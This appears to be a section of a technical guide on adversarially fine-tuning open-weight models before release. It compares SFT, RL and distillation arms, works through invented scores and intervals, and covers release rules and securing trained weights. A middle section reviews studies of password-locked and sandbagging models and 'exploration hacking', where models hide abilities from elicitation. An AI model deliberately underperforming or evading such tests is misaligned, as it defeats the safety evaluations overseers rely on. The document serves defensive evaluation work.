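RL can only reinforce answers that the student sometimes produces. If distillation comes first, the student may learn methods it would never have tried, and RL can then reinforce them. If SFT comes last, it can disrupt behavior learned during RL, as may have happened in the gpt-oss trial. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites work in which later RL recovered abilities that a model had lost during SFT. The last stage should therefore be RL wherever the assessor can score answers reliably.

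Researchers disagree about how well SFT followed by RL works. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which this order could do worse than RL alone, and another in which it did best once the researchers had fixed bugs in the training software. For a worst-case estimate, the assessor should use whichever of the two arms scores higher.

Too much SFT can also hurt. *SPEAR* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics, using part of the data for SFT and the rest for RL. The student did best with 30% for SFT. *SPEAR* attributes the decline at larger shares to the student overfitting to the teacher's answers and trying fewer alternatives during RL. Larger SFT shares also left less data for RL, which could explain some of the decline.

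The student that scores best after SFT won't necessarily score best after RL, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns in its subtitle. The survey mentions evidence that versions from early in SFT are better starting points for RL. An assessor should save several versions of the student during SFT and run RL on two or three of them, including an early one.

The RL stage may not need to be long. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with only 50 steps of RL after SFT, a tenth of the usual number. On the main benchmarks, it still beat two methods that mix the teacher's answers into RL, and its training took 55% and 41% as much compute as theirs. Fifty steps might be too few for long agent tasks, where useful rewards are rarer.

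### When the teacher's style doesn't suit the student

A teacher may plan at greater length than the student, use tools differently or check its work at different points. SFT trains the student to imitate these habits. The student can copy them without the skill that makes them useful, and it can also lose good habits of its own.

Training can make a model much worse at some tasks, even when the model learns from itself. In *ACLArena*, such training raised the score on multi-step search from 25.0 to 38.0, but lowered the score on a set of telecoms customer-service tasks from 45.9 to 21.7 and the score for following instructions from 84.8 to 53.6. If a dangerous task needs all three skills, a student like this could do worse overall despite being better at searching. The assessor should therefore run a few general benchmarks in every arm.

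The assessor can estimate the mismatch before training by computing the student's average −log *p*(*y*|*x*) on the teacher's answers, which is the loss that SFT minimises. If the value is high, meaning that the student assigns the answers low probability, the student can reword them before training. Rewording didn't help in the gpt-oss trial, but the teacher there may have had little to add in any style.

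### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) tested how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured each model's real ability with the password, and tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password.

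On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many the team used.

Even training on good demonstrations sometimes failed to recover the locked model's full ability. When the task was to explain a bug in code, training on reference explanations left the model well below its real ability, while training on explanations from the strong version of the same model recovered nearly all of it. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, so training on a closed teacher's outputs could fail for the same reason when the teacher's style is very different from the student's.

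Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the gain from a teacher may have nothing to do with the quality of its answers. This is a good reason to include the arm with the student's own outputs.

RL was less reliable than SFT on good demonstrations. It worked when the locked model already got some answers right, but did badly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found a solution. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Exploration Hacking* that RL alone can miss a hidden ability that SFT on correct examples reveals. They also checked that the same RL worked on an ordinary model.

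Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether one team could identify the models in which another team had concealed abilities. Anti-refusal training recovered none of the hidden performance, while SFT on one correct demonstration from a stronger Claude model recovered all of it. The anti-refusal arm therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can already do.

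However, the single demonstration also raised the scores of some ordinary models, by 10 percentage points in two cases. One model with a hidden ability gained about 35 points on a cyber exercise, although the password had raised its score by only 13. A large gain from very little data therefore doesn't prove that someone had hidden the ability.

These results suggest that the assessor could add a low-effort control to the test by training a copy of the student on a handful of the teacher's best answers. If this copy gains nearly as much as one trained on 10,000 answers, the teacher's answers are mostly eliciting ability the student already has, and a closed provider's defences would make little difference.

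Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for its own reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned to hide their abilities from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to do so later. All these models already had the abilities, so the experiments can't show how well SFT teaches new ones.

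### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the harm that people could do with the retrained model. The assessor estimates it by comparing the model's best score with a danger threshold. Marginal risk is the harm that the release adds to what people can already do, so estimating it requires a comparison with models they already have.

Attackers can also train an already public model on a closed model's answers, so the assessor has to give the reference model the same training as the new one. Wallace and colleagues didn't do this in the gpt-oss study, and the omission makes releasing the new model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that gives neither model this training will make the opposite error if the new model learns more from a strong closed model than the reference model does, because the test will miss that added danger.

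The best reference is the public model that scores highest after training, which may not be the one that scored highest before. An assessor could train both the strongest public model overall and the strongest one that runs on the same hardware as the new model, since small groups often can't run the largest models.

Benchmark scores don't capture all of the marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues mention that models can also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they make things up.

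### A worked example

These invented scores come from a student, a reference model and a closed teacher on the same test, where the danger threshold is 50.

| Model and training | Score |
|---|---|
| Student with refusals removed | 30 |
| Student after RL | 38 |
| Student after distillation and RL | 47 |
| Closed teacher, used as the strong model | 70 |
| Reference model, untouched | 35 |
| Reference model after distillation and RL | 45 |

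Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is roughly how much it would vary if the assessor repeated the test. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, either way.

The student has closed this share of its original gap to the teacher:

PGR = (47 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 17/40 = 0.425

RL alone closed 8/40, or 20%, of the gap, so less than half of the 42.5% came from training that an attacker could do without a teacher. The PGR is also uncertain because of errors in the three scores, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 58%.

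Adding distillation to RL raised the score by 47 − 38 = 9 points. When two scores have independent errors, their difference has a standard error of

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54

so the 95% interval is 9 ± 6.9, or 2.1 to 15.9 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to large. If both versions of the student answer the same questions, they will tend to find the same ones hard, and the assessor can get a narrower interval by comparing them question by question. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 4.1 to 13.9.

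The student's score of 47 is below the threshold, but the upper end of its interval, 47 + 4.9 = 51.9, is above it. If nothing else is known about the student, there is about a one in nine chance that its true score is over 50.

The marginal difference is 47 − 45 = 2 points. If the assessor had left the reference model untouched, the difference would have been 47 − 35 = 12 points. The two-point difference has an interval of −4.9 to 8.9, so the result is consistent both with a release that adds nothing and with one that adds almost nine points.

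Someone who cares only about marginal risk might still argue for release because two points is a small difference, but small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warn. If each new model scores two points more than the last after training, the scores go from 45 to 47, 49 and 51, and the third release crosses the threshold.

The developer in this example should therefore hold the release and test more precisely. If the score stayed the same, a standard error of about 1.5 points would bring the upper end of the interval down to 50. On a pass-or-fail test, that would take about 1,060 questions instead of about 400. Small expert benchmarks are far less precise. The troubleshooting benchmark in the gpt-oss study has 52 questions, so a score of 47% with one attempt at each would have a standard error of about seven points.

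The assessor also has to account for the bias from picking the best of several arms. If six arms had equal true scores and standard errors of 2.5 points, the highest measured score would be about three points too high on average. Retesting the best student on new questions removes this bias.

### When the test finds no gain

Suppose the student had scored 40 after distillation and RL, two points more than after RL alone. The interval for the gain would be −4.9 to 8.9, so the closed teacher might have added almost nine points, and the assessor could not conclude that it made no difference. With these standard errors, the interval would exclude zero only about 29% of the time if the real gain were five points, and about 81% of the time if it were ten. A report should give the upper end of the interval for the gain, not just say that the test found no significant effect.

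Weak training can hide a gain. Casper and colleagues note that tampering test results are sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The assessor should try several settings and choose among them using questions that are not in the final evaluation. OpenAI did something similar in its cyber training, where it used one benchmark to decide when to stop and another for the final evaluation.

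The best check on the training is a positive control, in which the assessor runs the same procedure in a harmless domain where distillation should work. If the procedure can't reproduce a known gain, such as the roughly nine points that Llama 3.1 8B gained in mathematics from a thousand reasoning traces, it probably has a fault.

Mathematics may be too easy for a newer student, so the harmless domain should be one where the teacher is clearly ahead and the tasks resemble the dangerous ones. Troubleshooting ordinary laboratory protocols would suit a biology test, and fixing bugs in large programs would suit a cyber test. If distillation helps in the harmless domain but not in the dangerous one, the training procedure is unlikely to be the problem.

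A poor teacher can also produce a null result. A teacher that is only 10 points ahead might raise the student's score by about four points, which the test in the example would usually miss. The teacher's usable answers may also fail to cover the subject. To check for this, the assessor can compare the teacher's benchmark score with the quality of its answers in the training set. If the teacher scores well but its training answers are vague, the student had little to learn from.

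The benchmark may be too insensitive to detect an improvement. In the gpt-oss study, every model scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints, so even a large improvement might not have changed the scores. An assessor can check for this by testing a weak model, the student and the teacher. If all three score about the same, the benchmark is too hard, too easy or too noisy. Giving partial credit for each completed step would help with tests that are too hard.

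### Which results should affect the release

Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the whole range of versions other people could make from a released model. The verdict should therefore depend on the best-scoring arm, not on the average or the arm the developer considers most typical.

| Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The positive control failed | Delay, because the test can't support a verdict |
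| The upper end of the best arm's interval is below the threshold, and the controls worked | Release as planned |
| The score is below the threshold but the upper end is above it | Delay and test more precisely |
| The whole interval is above the threshold, and the trained reference is clearly lower | Keep the weights closed, or change the model and test it again |
| The whole interval is above the threshold, and the trained reference is about as high | Hold the release while outside experts review the absolute risk |

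The last case is the hardest. If attackers already have an equally dangerous model, withholding the new one protects people much less. But the new model may be cheaper to run or easier to train, and the two may score similarly only on this benchmark. The developer has also found that a public model is dangerous, which governments and that model's developer need to know whether or not the new model is released.

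"About as high" also needs a definition, because a test that fails to find a difference isn't evidence that two models are equally dangerous. The developer could decide before the test to accept a difference of up to three points, and then require the upper end of the interval to be below three. The worked example would fail, since its upper end is 8.9.

Some striking results shouldn't affect the release decision. Suppose a student improves from 5 to 20 and the teacher scores 40. The PGR is 15/35, or 0.43, almost the same as in the worked example, but the student is still 30 points below the threshold of 50. Conversely, if the model crosses the threshold after anti-refusal training alone, the developer already has enough reason to stop, whatever the result of the distillation arm.

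Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and not releasing it at all. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. One possible stage is a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a copy of the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to learn about misuse typically wouldn't want to restrict the training data. Allowing unrestricted data could reveal whether customers can make the model dangerous while the developer can still switch it off. But serious attackers may wait for the weights, so a trial period with no observed misuse is only weak evidence of safety.

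### Setting the thresholds in advance

After a test, a developer with a model ready to release has a strong incentive to decide that a borderline score is acceptable. METR, which didn't get to see OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, thinks developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. It recognises that new benchmarks make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before using them in any evaluation.

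Besides the threshold, the plan should specify the attacker's budget, the stopping rule, which arms count, how the assessor will choose between versions of the student, whether the score or the upper end of its interval has to be below the threshold, and how much marginal difference is acceptable. With only a threshold, a developer could still choose a convenient arm or interval after the tests.

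If publishing the plan would reveal too much, the developer can give it to an outside reviewer and also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan. When the results come out, the reviewer can check that the plan hasn't changed.

### What to publish and what to secure

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Other developers can't learn from unreported tests, and outsiders can't tell whether a low score came from a safe model or a poor test.

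A developer can report a good deal without helping attackers:

- the arms it ran, with every score and interval
- the type of teacher, the access tier and the dates of the queries
- the number of training examples and the refusal rate in each broad subject
- the reference models and the training they had
- the threshold, and when the developer set it
- the results of the positive control

The developer should keep the dangerous prompts, the teacher's answers, the detailed training settings and the trained weights out of the report. Vetted reviewers can examine these under an agreement. The positive control uses harmless data, so the developer could publish it in full, if the teacher's provider agrees, and let anyone check that the training procedure works.

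A positive finding needs more care because, if a particular combination of teacher and subject makes open models dangerous, an attacker could use even a general description of it. The developer should tell the teacher's provider first, and withhold the teacher's name and the exact subject until the provider has had time to respond.

The trained student is more dangerous than the model the developer plans to release, and it has no safeguards. The developer should train and test it on machines without an open internet connection, encrypt the weights, limit access to a few named people and log every use. If the evaluation needs web browsing, the assessor can block all sites except those it requires.

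Some training methods store only the changes to the original model, in a small file called an adapter. Once the original weights are public, anyone who obtains the adapter can rebuild the dangerous version. The developer therefore has to protect adapters as carefully as full models.

The safest default is to decide before the test when the trained models will be deleted, and to delete them on that date. Deletion should cover intermediate versions, backups, copies held by contractors and the student's answers to dangerous questions. It should also cover the teacher's answers, since someone who has them can train another student for a few thousand dollars. A developer with a good reason to keep one copy longer, such as letting a reviewer repeat the evaluation, should name the person responsible for it and set a new deletion date. An agreement with the teacher's provider may require earlier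 deletion.

### Fitting the test into the time before release

Running six arms three times each on a student and one reference model takes 36 training runs, which may be too many for the last weeks before a release. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attacks a test needs and which are redundant.

Much of the work can be done before the final student is available. The assessor can collect the teacher's answers, train the reference models and run the positive control months in advance. It can also rehearse the whole procedure on an earlier version of the student. Only the experimental arms that use the final student have to wait for it, and those runs can use the settings that worked best in rehearsal.

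If time is still short, the assessor should start with anti-refusal training alone, RL alone, and distillation followed by RL, because these arms are the most likely to show whether the student can reach the threshold. The arms that use SFT on the student's own outputs and on public text mainly help identify the source of a gain, so the assessor can postpone them if the best score is far below the threshold and the positive control worked. If the score is close to the threshold, the assessor should first use the remaining time for repeated runs and more test questions.

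Skipping the RL arms to save money would leave out the strongest attacker. A developer that can't finish them in time can offer the model through its own API first and publish the weights once the test is complete.
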